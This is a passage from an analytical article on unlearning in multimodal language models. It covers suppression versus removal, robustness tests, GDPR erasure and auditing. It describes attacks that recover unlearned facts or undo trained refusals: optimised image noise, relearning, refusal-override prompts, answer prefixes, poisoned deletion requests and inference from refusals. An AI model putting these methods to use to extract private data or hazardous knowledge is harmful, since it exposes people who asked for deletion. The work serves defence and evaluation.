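The results for MANU and UNDIAL fit suppression somewhat better. Their scores fell by about 0.05, to 0.666 and 0.722, below the retain-only model's 0.760. After the same training, these models gave better answers than one that had never learned the facts. MANU's result is hard to interpret, however, because its answers already overlapped with the reference wording much more than the fully trained model's did. Chen and colleagues also report only one amount of relearning for each method, although their protocol calls for several, which would show whether the unlearned models learned faster.

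Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. The model wrecked by gradient ascent relearned almost nothing from the same training, staying at 0.997, and it remembered other people no better. If an unlearned model relearns faster than a retain-only model, that is good evidence that something survived, though it could be the phrasing of the answers as well as the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* found this faster relearning in text-only models.

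## Methods designed to resist recovery

Developers of newer unlearning methods for multimodal language models often test whether attacks can recover the facts that were meant to be removed. A method can pass such a test either by removing the fact or by blocking only the route that the attack uses. In most of these tests, the developers chose the attacks themselves, and few of the attacks were adapted to the method being tested.

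### Changing only the visual part

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, try to stop a model from recognising a face. Like HFRU, their method leaves the language model unchanged, but it trains the projector as well as the vision encoder. Training these two parts with only the usual forgetting and retention losses reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench picture questions from 45.8 to 15.8 per cent for the people to forget and from 45.2 to 20.5 per cent for the people to keep. Both results are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

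Wang and colleagues therefore add a term for portraits of the people to keep:

distillation loss = ‖new projector output − original projector output‖²

This keeps the embeddings of those portraits close to their old values, while the embeddings of forgotten faces can move. The researchers argue that the training signal from the usual losses, which depend on the model's answer, weakens as it passes back through the frozen language model, whereas the new term acts directly on the visual part. The method also prunes neurons that respond strongly to the forgotten portraits and restricts training to selected weights. The full version lowered accuracy to 29.8 per cent for the people to forget and kept it at 45.0 per cent for the others. The effect was smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on the forgotten people fell only from 55.2 to 42.8 per cent.

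To test relearning, Wang and colleagues trained unlearned LLaVA models for five passes on 20 per cent of the forgotten image data. Accuracy rose from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent with their method, from 29.1 to 37.4 with MMUnlearner and from 38.6 to 42.9 with MANU. The original model's accuracy was 45.8 per cent, so the models regained about 8, 50 and 60 per cent of their lost accuracy, respectively.

This is better evidence than slow relearning in a model badly damaged by gradient ascent, because this model still recognised the people it was meant to remember. But the experiment did not include a retain-only model given the same training.

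The protection also covers only the face. The method keeps textual knowledge by design, and the unlearned model correctly answered 35.8 per cent of typed questions about the forgotten people, down from 38.4 per cent. Even this small drop is odd, because a frozen language model that receives no picture should answer exactly as before. In the relearning experiment, the same text test starts at 43.2 per cent instead of 35.8. Differences of one or two points in these results are therefore unreliable.

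Freezing the language model cut training time by more than half, and the distillation term added only about 1 GB of memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider who also wants to delete the textual knowledge could run a text unlearning method afterwards.

### Separating forgetting from refusing

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by two failures. A model trained only to avoid the correct answer tends to make up another one, and a model trained to refuse may still prefer the correct answer when it has to choose.

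They demonstrated the second failure by steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards refusal without changing its weights. The steered model got none of 120 multiple-choice questions right. When they told it to output one of the four option letters and nothing else, it got 55 right (45.83 per cent). The unsteered model got 77 right.

Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD) trains forgetting and refusing separately. For forgetting, it applies the NPO loss only to the words that carry the fact. In "She lives in Oslo, Norway", it would make "Oslo" and "Norway" less likely and leave "She lives in" alone.

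To train the model to refuse, FASD has it generate eight answers to each forget-set question. A frozen copy of the original model, whose prompt states that it has no information about the person, computes probabilities for every next token in those answers, and the model is trained towards these probabilities. The frozen copy still contains the fact and may complete it if an answer already includes the beginning, so FASD sets the probability of the fact's tokens to zero before training. For people whose information should be kept, the frozen copy's prompt includes the correct answer, and the model is trained to answer as the copy does.

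With 5 per cent of the invented people in the forget set, multiple-choice accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B was as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Original model | After FASD |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, refusal allowed | 61.67 | 5.00 |
| Forgotten people, refusal not allowed | 64.17 | 15.83 |
| The same, averaged over four orders of the options | 56.04 | 27.71 |
| Forgotten people, reworded questions and altered photos | 60.83 | 40.00 |
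| People to keep | 59.79 | 62.33 |

The forced-choice results are the most informative. Averaged over the four orders, the model did little better than guessing. The researchers also checked whether it had learned to rank the correct answer last. Of the 120 correct answers, the model ranked 19 first, 36 second, 36 third and 29 last, so an attacker would not benefit from picking the option it ranked last.

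The 40 per cent accuracy on reworded questions with altered photos is less reassuring. In a separate test with the original photos, rewording alone left accuracy at 3.89 per cent, so the altered photos probably account for most of the difference. Someone with another picture of the same person might then be able to recover the information without optimised noise. On free-form questions of this kind, ROUGE-L fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. A refusal would share few words with the reference answer, so the model was apparently still answering instead of refusing.

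However, a score of 40 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the facts survived. In the *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* experiments, a retain-only LLaVA model also scored about 40 per cent on reworded questions with new pictures. Chen, Wen and colleagues don't report results for a retain-only model of their own, so it's unclear how much of the score is guesswork.

They credit the forgetting part of the training with removing the model's preference for the correct answer, but in their ablation that part wasn't enough on its own. On the forced-choice test, the model scored 50.00 per cent with only the refusing part and 58.33 per cent with only the forgetting part, not far below the original model. Its score fell to 15.83 per cent only when the two were combined, and it isn't clear why.

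They also tried four prompt-based attacks: putting unrelated text before the question, rewording it, telling the model to ignore any learned refusal, and starting the model's answer with "The correct answer is:". (The main text describes this last attack as supplying the target answer, but the wording in the appendix contains no personal information.) Accuracy stayed between 1.67 and 3.89 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so these results mainly show that the model kept refusing. Combining the attacks with a forced choice would test whether it still has the knowledge.

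FASD trains a LoRA add-on, which anyone could remove if a developer released it as a separate file. For the attack tests, Chen, Wen and colleagues merged the add-on into the model's weights. Merging stops people from simply removing it, but they could still train the model further, which none of the four attacks involves.

The model lost little general usefulness. It wrongly refused 1.16 per cent of questions about people it was meant to remember, and its accuracy on real celebrities fell from 80.55 to 78.20 per cent. But forgetting weakened as the forget set grew. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell by 56.67 points when the set contained 5 per cent of the profiles, but by only 38.11 points when it contained 15 per cent.

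### Choosing what to train towards

A method that gives the model a new target must also choose that target. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* compares targets by how much private information they still contain and how far they are from the model's ordinary output. "I don't know," for example, reveals nothing private, but the original model would almost never have said it. In experiments that varied the targets of two existing methods, forgetting was weaker when the targets contained more private information, and the model was damaged more when they were further from its ordinary output.

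FPD (FFN-Perturbed Self-Distillation) trains a model to match the output of a perturbed, frozen copy of the original model. When the copy processes a portrait, FPD sets the strongest activations in its MLP layers to zero, on the assumption that these activations retrieve the private facts. When the copy processes text, FPD does the same at names and other key words.

The researchers tested Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, after it had unlearned 5 per cent of the fictional people in another benchmark, S-MLLMUn Bench. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the private keywords. General capability is the average score on two ordinary image benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

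| Method | Adversarial prompt | Question written into the image | Repeated sampling | Average attack success | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.38 | 29.38 | 85.38 | 68.89 | 46.49 |
| SMFA | 57.54 | 17.23 | 68.00 | 47.20 | 38.78 |
| UNDIAL | 37.27 | 18.31 | 55.85 | 36.45 | 42.30 |
| ASU | 27.92 | 12.77 | 36.62 | 25.91 | 38.30 |
| "I don't know" training | 12.38 | 8.00 | 11.08 | 8.79 | 35.12 |
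| FPD | 8.23 | 9.23 | 16.00 | 10.12 | 39.79 |

ASU trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly, which weakens recall. The sampling column shows the share of questions where at least one sampled answer succeeded. The average also includes the share of individual samples that succeeded, so it counts the sampling attack twice. Without that extra figure, "I don't know" training and FPD would be less than one point apart.

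"I don't know" training had the lowest average attack success, but it cut the model's general capability score by about a quarter, from 46.49 to 35.12. FPD reduced the score by about a seventh. Both methods also damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. On picture questions about people it was not meant to forget, the share of answers with the right keywords fell from 83.1 per cent to 57.8 per cent with FPD and 43.9 per cent with "I don't know" training.

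The strong result for "I don't know" training seems to contradict Patil and colleagues, who found that training a model to give an empty answer was their weakest defence. The results probably differ because their attacker could collect 20 candidate answers, whereas in the Gemma experiment the model had to state the correct one. As in the steering experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, a fact that the model no longer states may still be easy to pick out from alternatives. The 8.79 per cent therefore measures how well the refusal holds and gives little information about how much knowledge the model has lost.

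Guessing matters less here than in the multiple-choice tests. Before Gemma4-E4B learned the profiles, almost none of its answers contained the right keywords, so the attacks that still succeeded after FPD were probably real leaks. However, the researchers did not run the same attacks on that earlier model.

### Learning from a copy that can't see the face

In *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) also use a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, but change its input instead of its activations. The teacher receives random noise in place of the portrait and an instruction to withhold private information. The model being trained receives the real portrait and the plain question, and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

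If the question refers only to "this person", a teacher without the portrait cannot identify the subject. Its output can therefore serve as a low-compute substitute for the answers of a model that never learned the face. The choice of image made a large difference. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a random-noise image reduced ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.571 to 0.200, while adding strong noise to the real portrait reduced it only to 0.409, and a plain white image only to 0.420.

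The researchers tested resistance with a prompt meant to override the instruction to withhold information. The unlearned model's ROUGE-L rose only from 0.200 to 0.220, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 35.00 per cent. The same prompt raised the original model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.83 to 45.83 per cent when the instruction was only in its prompt, close to the 49.17 per cent it scored without any instruction.

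This comparison is a weak test of the method because the override prompt counters an instruction that the model no longer receives after training, so there is little to override. The method also has no particular reason to resist noisy pictures, though its name may suggest that it does. Only the teacher receives noise, while the model being trained is given clean portraits, and the noise is random rather than chosen to bring facts back.

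Fill-in-the-blank accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 23.91 to 10.86 per cent, but on new versions of the questions and photos it rose from 10.87 to 13.04 per cent. The percentages fit a test of 46 sentences, so the rise is from five correct answers to six. A test that small can't show whether the forgetting carried over to new photos.

The method's damage to knowledge it was meant to preserve varied greatly between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept almost all of its multiple-choice accuracy on the people to remember (50.80 per cent, compared with 51.62 before). On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell more for the people to remember (from 66.46 to 43.72 per cent) than for the people to forget (from 63.33 to 50.00).

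### Defences against POPS

*POPS* tested two additions to gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One was head projection, the best of Patil and colleagues' defences, which keeps the answer out of intermediate layers. The other was adding five paraphrases of each question to the unlearning data. The original model scored 43.52 per cent on the multiple-choice test.

| Unlearning | Accuracy before attack, % | After attack, % | Points regained | Recovery rate |
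|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.2 | 42.9 | 2.7 | 82% |
| With head projection | 39.1 | 41.6 | 2.5 | 57% |
| With five paraphrases | 38.9 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 41% |

The recovery rates make the defences look more effective than they were. With head projection, the attack regained almost as many points of accuracy as without it. The rate fell mainly because the defended model had lost more accuracy before the attack, so a similar gain was a smaller share of the loss. With paraphrases, the attack regained less, but the model still ended at 40.8 per cent accuracy, slightly above the undefended model before any attack. The benefit is clearer on ROUGE-L, where the attack restored 57 per cent of the lost score without a defence, 39 per cent with head projection and 25 per cent with paraphrases.

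Unlearning more aggressively does not solve the problem, because it damages the model too much. A second pass of gradient ascent stopped POPS but left the model of little use, and after a third pass the model answered no questions about anyone correctly. KL minimisation with a higher learning rate and three passes had the same result.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the unlearning process, so that the model learns to withstand it. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, did this for text-only models with a method they call latent adversarial unlearning. Each round has two steps. The first looks for a small change v to the model's hidden states that makes the forgotten answer as likely as possible. The second updates the weights so that the answer stays unlikely even with that change:

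choose the weights to minimise: the largest value over v of log P(answer | question, hidden states + v) + retention loss

The limit on the size of v determines how strong an attack the model trains against. Plain gradient ascent corresponds to v = 0, so it only makes the answer unlikely in the hidden states that the training prompts produce. Yuan and colleagues built adversarial versions of gradient ascent and NPO, and reported that these resisted optimised prompts better but also removed some related knowledge.

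The approach seems well suited to defending against SUA, because the attack's faint noise in a portrait works by changing the hidden states. A multimodal version could search for changes to the pixels, the projector's output or the language model's hidden states. This search slows training. With five search steps per weight update, each update needs about six times as many gradient computations. The model may also remain vulnerable to larger changes than those used in training, or to other kinds, such as a new photo or further training. Performance on clean pictures may also suffer, as Malik and colleagues found with direct adversarial training of a standard MLLM.

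None of the four multimodal methods above includes such a search. Head projection comes closest, but the attacker it trains against reads the hidden states in only one way and doesn't adapt as the model changes.

### Noise optimised against the defence

No one appears to have published a test of these four methods against SUA-style noise from an attacker who knows the defence. These methods build the defence into the weights, so such an attacker would search for noise using the defended model itself. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* ran SUA on ten other methods, including MMUnlearner, but its small test couldn't separate suppressed facts from guesses.

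The result would be especially informative for Wang and colleagues' method. The language model still contains every fact, so recovery depends on what the altered vision encoder does with a forgotten face. If the encoder only moves the embeddings of all forgotten faces in a similar direction, one universal pattern might move them back. If it makes the faces indistinguishable from each other, a universal pattern can't restore the differences, because the pattern is the same for every face.

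The altered photos give reason to doubt FASD. If ordinary changes to a portrait weaken the forgetting, a search for the most harmful change could weaken it more. Both tests would need the same retain-only control as SUA.

### Starting without the facts

Leaving information out of the training data can make it harder to recover than suppressing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted relearning far better than models with safeguards added after training, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their unrelated abilities did not decline. They could still use the dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

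Filtering is of limited use for private facts because a deletion request usually comes after training. The provider would have to find every mention and photo of Lena Forsberg, including photos without her name, and then train again. Relearning is also different for private facts, since a dangerous field of knowledge takes a lot of text to teach, while one sentence can teach an address. An attacker who has that sentence doesn't need the model. Filtering is useful against attackers who don't have the address, because the model contains nothing for them to recover.

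Distillation into a fresh model avoids some of that searching. A developer first applies a standard unlearning method to the original model, then trains a new model with random initial weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Facts that remain in the old model but never appear in its outputs can't pass to the new one.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, makes unlearning harder to reverse in text-only models. They first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted material. It imitated the outputs well, but a few steps of further training brought the material back. The material was much harder to restore when the imitating model started from random weights. They also tried a method that needs less computation, adding noise to the unlearned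 model's weights and then repairing the damage through distillation. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is still far too much computation to repeat for every unlearning request, and much of the evidence comes from small models with simple language and arithmetic tasks.

This matters for FASD, FPD and visual-noise guided distillation, which are also called distillation but train a copy of the original model. The copy starts with all the facts in its weights, as did the imitating model that relearned so quickly. Changing the teacher can improve the model's outputs, but it doesn't provide the protection that comes from starting with new weights.

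A fresh start would also have to include the whole MLLM. Neither text-only experiment had a vision encoder, which developers often take from a model already trained on photos and captions, so it may bring its own associations between faces and names. A new model can also learn private information from its teacher's outputs. *Rethinking Supervision Targets* effectively tested this by taking a model that had never seen the profiles and training it on the paper's unlearning targets. With FPD's text targets, Gemma4-E4B learned 6.67 per cent of the private answers. When the activations for key words in the answers were left undisturbed, it learned 44 per cent.

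## What a claim of deletion is worth for privacy, safety and auditing

Few providers will retrain a model from scratch for every deletion request, so most claims of deletion will be about a model that once learned the fact and may still contain it. The value of such a claim depends first on who has the weights.

A provider that hosts its model can withhold output scores, filter images and answers, limit queries and close a leak the day someone reports it. Lena Forsberg's address may still be in the weights, but an outsider has to get past these defenses to extract it. In the SUA experiments, the best attack available to outsiders, drawing text into the image, recovered very few answers. Suppression combined with filters may well be enough to stop them.

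A provider that publishes the weights gives up these defences, because users can attack or retrain copies that the provider can't correct. Publishing the weights also limits what unlearning can do. If the original model was public before Lena Forsberg asked for deletion, an attacker can ignore the unlearned version and ask the original where she lives.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on any of six grounds. One is that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Another is that the person objected to the processing and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.

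Private companies that scrape the web for AI training often rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of consent, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators. When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object to the use of their data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including freedom of expression, so a politician who wants a model to forget a public vote would have a weaker case than a private person who wants it to forget her address.

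Article 17 doesn't mention models or weights, but Article 18 gives a reason not to treat a suppressed fact as erased. It lets a person ask for restriction, which means that the organisation may store the data but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent or for a few other reasons. When the processing was unlawful, the person can choose restriction instead of erasure. This separate right would have little purpose if keeping data without using them already counted as erasure. The argument rests on the structure of the law, not on a court ruling.

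Article 19 requires the organisation to tell everyone who received the data that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If thousands of strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the provider could probably rely on that exception, and the old copies would stay unchanged.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), is that regulators have to decide case by case, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

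- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model
- that someone obtains personal data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what that person already knows. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it and it contains no personal data to erase.

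The EDPB notes that measures aimed at a model's output may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without making direct extraction any harder. It also tells regulators that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft from July 2026, add detail. They cover data in general, but under the 2024 opinion, regulators should use the latest anonymisation guidance when they assess a model. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Mondaq's legal summary *Guidelines On Anonymization* (2026), so the text may still change.

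In the draft, the EDPB repeats that information can be anonymous even if the likelihood of identifying someone isn't zero. Following a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, it also accepts that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But it cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify the person. It says that a contractual ban, such as a licence that forbids attacks on a model, doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only complement technical measures, and that lack of skill isn't a reliable barrier, since an attacker may be able to hire someone.

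### The noise attack under this test

Suppose a provider has unlearned Lena Forsberg's address and published the weights, and a regulator asks whether someone is reasonably likely to use an attack like SUA. An attacker can download the weights, and could get the few unlearned examples the search needs by requesting deletion of their own data. For models as small as those in the SUA experiments, the computation shouldn't cost much.

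The provider's better argument is that the attack is usually wrong. With the noise, the model filled in about one blank in five correctly, and an attacker can't tell which one. The test in the draft guidelines is whether a technique gives a result precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently, and a one-in-five chance of the right address may fall short of that. However, the 2024 opinion covers probabilistic extraction and requires its likelihood to be insignificant for every person. An average over 600 questions can't establish this, because if the noise brought back one woman's address every time and nobody else's, the average would be very low but the model would still fail the test.

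A regulator would also need to know whether the answers come from the person's data. The draft guidelines suggest comparing what can be inferred from two versions of the data, one produced with the person's records and one without. This is the same idea as the retain-only control, applied to one person. Zhang and colleagues didn't run that control, so their results wouldn't prove to a regulator that a model still contains someone's data.

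An inconclusive attack leaves the provider with more testing to do, because the provider has to show that the model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

For a hosted model, whether the address still counts as personal data may differ between the users and the provider. Users who see only the model's text output might have an insignificant chance of recovering the address. The provider has the weights, so it could run white-box attacks, and it may have kept the original model. If it can recover the address with reasonable effort, the address is still personal data for the provider, and its obligations continue even if its users cannot recover it.

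On the present evidence, a provider can reasonably say that it has made an address hard for users to obtain, but usually not that it has erased it. Suppression is arguably adequate here, because the law tolerates an insignificant risk, most people who might misuse Lena Forsberg's address are ordinary users, and a filter that works today protects her better than a perfect method that doesn't exist. The EDPB lends this view some support by listing measures against memorisation, regurgitation and attacks among the safeguards relevant to a developer's claim of legitimate interest. But a safeguard for data that an organisation still holds does not erase them, and Ren and colleagues think that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal.

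### A home address and a dangerous capability

Unlearning is also meant to stop models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. *SafeEraser* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of unlearning in MLLMs, pairs images with questions and measures how well a model forgets harmful content and how useful it remains. The paper reports that existing methods often make models forget too much, so that they also refuse harmless questions, and it introduces a loss term to reduce this.

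Experts disagree about whether safety needs deeper unlearning than privacy does. Ren and colleagues suggest that blocking harmful knowledge may require only suppression. Shankar and colleagues, by contrast, set the higher standard for safety. They consider "true forgetting", which makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. For memorised personal data, they consider it enough to weaken the information in the model's internal representations. They found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

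In their surveys, Ren and colleagues ask what each use of unlearning requires, including legal compliance, while Shankar and colleagues ask how much access a determined attacker will have. Suppression may be enough for a hosted assistant that should turn away casual requests. But if released weights could help someone make a weapon, the attackers who matter most are those with the time and skill to undo the suppression.

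Partial recovery also means something different in the two cases. One short answer can reveal a full address, so if an attack recovers addresses for a fifth of the people who asked for deletion, those people have lost all the protection unlearning was supposed to give them.

A dangerous procedure may need many correct details. Suppose it has ten steps and an attack recovers each one independently with a probability of 0.2. The chance of recovering all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. At 0.9 per step, it is 35 per cent. But an attacker who finds eight of the steps in textbooks needs only two from the model, and the chance of recovering both at 0.2 each is 4 per cent. An expert might also notice and correct wrong steps. A low recovery rate is therefore more reassuring for a complex capability than for a single fact such as an address, but only if the missing details are hard to find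 elsewhere. Even then, a small chance may be unacceptable because the possible harm is much greater.

All of this is inferred from experiments on private facts, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test SUA on models that had unlearned dangerous content. There is some reason to expect noise to work there too. If SUA's pattern acts partly as a general instruction to answer, it could undo a trained refusal more easily than it brings back a particular address. Attackers already use optimised pictures to make ordinary MLLMs comply with harmful requests, and in *One Modality to Forget Them All* even written requests in images brought back some unlearned behaviour. However, the instructions a model gives when it complies may still be wrong or incomplete. A useful safety test would have experts grade the model's answers and compare them with those of a model that never learned the subject, under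 the same attack.

### How a provider could fake unlearning

A dishonest provider can easily fake deletion when Lena Forsberg asks for proof. It can give the model a hidden instruction never to discuss her, or add a filter that blocks any answer containing both her name and "Oslo". It can train the model to fail the exact questions in a public benchmark. It could also send queries from the auditor's account to a different model. In each case, the original association can stay in the weights.

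An auditor who sees only the model's text output will find it hard to tell these tricks from deletion. New photos, reworded questions and questions by name will expose a crude filter, but a thorough one could pass all these tests. Attacks aren't conclusive either. In the *POPS* experiments, even a model that still had every fact looked partly unlearned when it was instructed not to answer.

Access to the weights helps a lot, because the auditor can test the model without the filter and the hidden instruction, optimise noise, compress the model and train it further. The auditor must also check that the service uses those weights, for example by sending the same random, unannounced questions to the service and to the auditor's copy and comparing the answers. Filters and random sampling in the service will keep the answers from matching exactly.

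Even with complete access, an auditor can't prove from the model itself that certain data was never used to train it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that different training data can lead to the same model. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on the average gradient of a batch of examples. If a batch with Lena Forsberg's data would change the weights in almost the same way as a batch without it, a provider could train on the first and list only the second in its training record. An auditor who repeated the training from that record would arrive at nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that an auditor can only check whether the provider followed a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

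A later paper, *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), is just as pessimistic about checking such claims. It presents ways for a provider to pass two kinds of check while keeping the information it was supposed to remove. In the first, people plant a hidden mark in their data and later test whether the model still reacts to it. In the second, the provider supplies a record of the unlearning that others can reproduce.

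These results concern whether a model used someone's data, which isn't quite the same as whether anyone can extract a fact from the model. A model trained on Lena Forsberg's profile might not have memorised her address, while another might reveal it because it was trained on a news article that nobody included in the forget set. For her safety, it matters more whether anyone can extract the address. An auditor can show that this is possible by recovering the address where a retain-only model fails to reveal it, but can't show that it is impossible.

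### Deletion requests as a weapon

A system that accepts deletion requests also gives attackers a way to influence the model. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack on text-only models that exploits their tendency to answer badly when they detect forgotten material. A malicious user submits a deletion request in which common, harmless words appear more often than usual. Unlearning then makes the model treat those words as forgotten material, so it starts to fail for ordinary users who type them.

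The proposed defence limits how far the forgetting spreads by adding a term to the training objective. Providers could also check requests for unusual wording before acting on them. An attacker might try the same thing on an MLLM with pictures, for example by submitting many portraits with the same plain background in the hope that the model then fails on other portraits with that background. This seems plausible, but it is only extrapolated from the text result.

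Deletion can also reveal what a person wanted to hide. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, attacked text-only models using only their written answers. In their example, a medical assistant has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers similar questions about other patients but refuses to answer about this patient, the refusal reveals the link.

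The attacker starts with questions that the model was not meant to forget, and splits them into names and templates such as "Where was … born?". The attacker then combines names with templates and checks each answer for signs of refusal. A refusal counts as evidence that the name was meant to be forgotten, and a normal answer counts as evidence against it. Templates that draw refusals about many unrelated people get less weight, because those refusals are weak evidence about any one person. The attacker uses most of the queries on the most promising combinations, then asks the same set of questions about each of the likeliest names. A large gap in refusal rates is taken as the boundary between forgotten names and the rest.

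Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three models and three benchmarks. They report that the attack identified the forgotten name or pair of names with 100 per cent accuracy, and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions with up to 99.7 per cent fewer queries than trying every combination would need. The attacker had a considerable advantage, because the forgotten names also appeared in the retained questions, so the list of candidates always included the right name. Against a real service, an attacker would have to guess whom to check. That is easy for an employer, a former partner or anyone else who already suspects a particular person.

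If an unlearned model refuses to answer, the refusal can reveal that someone asked for deletion. A plausible false answer hides the request better, but it spreads a falsehood about a real person, and the EDPB counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information as personal data too. A model that declines to give any private person's home address would avoid both problems, because its refusal to give Lena Forsberg's would look like all the others.

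### What an honest claim contains

The claim "We have deleted your data from our model" is too vague to check. A provider should specify what it tried to remove, such as a face, a name or one address. It should also name the model version, say whether it tested compressed copies, and disclose whether the original model is still in use or available for download.

The provider then has to state what access it assumed an attacker would have. "Users who see only text couldn't recover the address" is a reasonable claim for a hosted model and nearly useless for released weights. The provider also has to describe the attacks, including the number of queries, the amount of further training and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. The EDPB wants regulators to look for similar documentation, including the threat model, who tested the model, when and how, the results, and what the provider has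 told people about the remaining risk.

Auditors should pay more attention to sample size. If an attack recovers none of 600 facts chosen at random, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent (3 divided by 600, a standard approximation for 95 per cent confidence). Among 10,000 unlearned facts, up to about 50 could still leak. The legal test applies to every person, so someone at particular risk, such as a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, should be able to have her own case tested.

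The provider should report how a model trained only on the retained data performs under the same attacks. If the provider can't train one, it should say so and state what comparison it used instead. It should also report what the unlearned model can still do, including how accurately it answers questions about people who are similar to those whose information was removed but whose own information was meant to be kept, because general benchmarks can miss damage of that kind.

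The wording of a deletion claim should match the evidence. The EDPB says that organisations shouldn't call data anonymous if people are still identifiable. Similarly, a provider that has only blocked an answer shouldn't call it erased. The claim should also be dated, because attacks improve and more information becomes available. For the same reason, the draft guidelines recommend reassessing anonymised data periodically. A theft of the weights would be a reason to reassess immediately.
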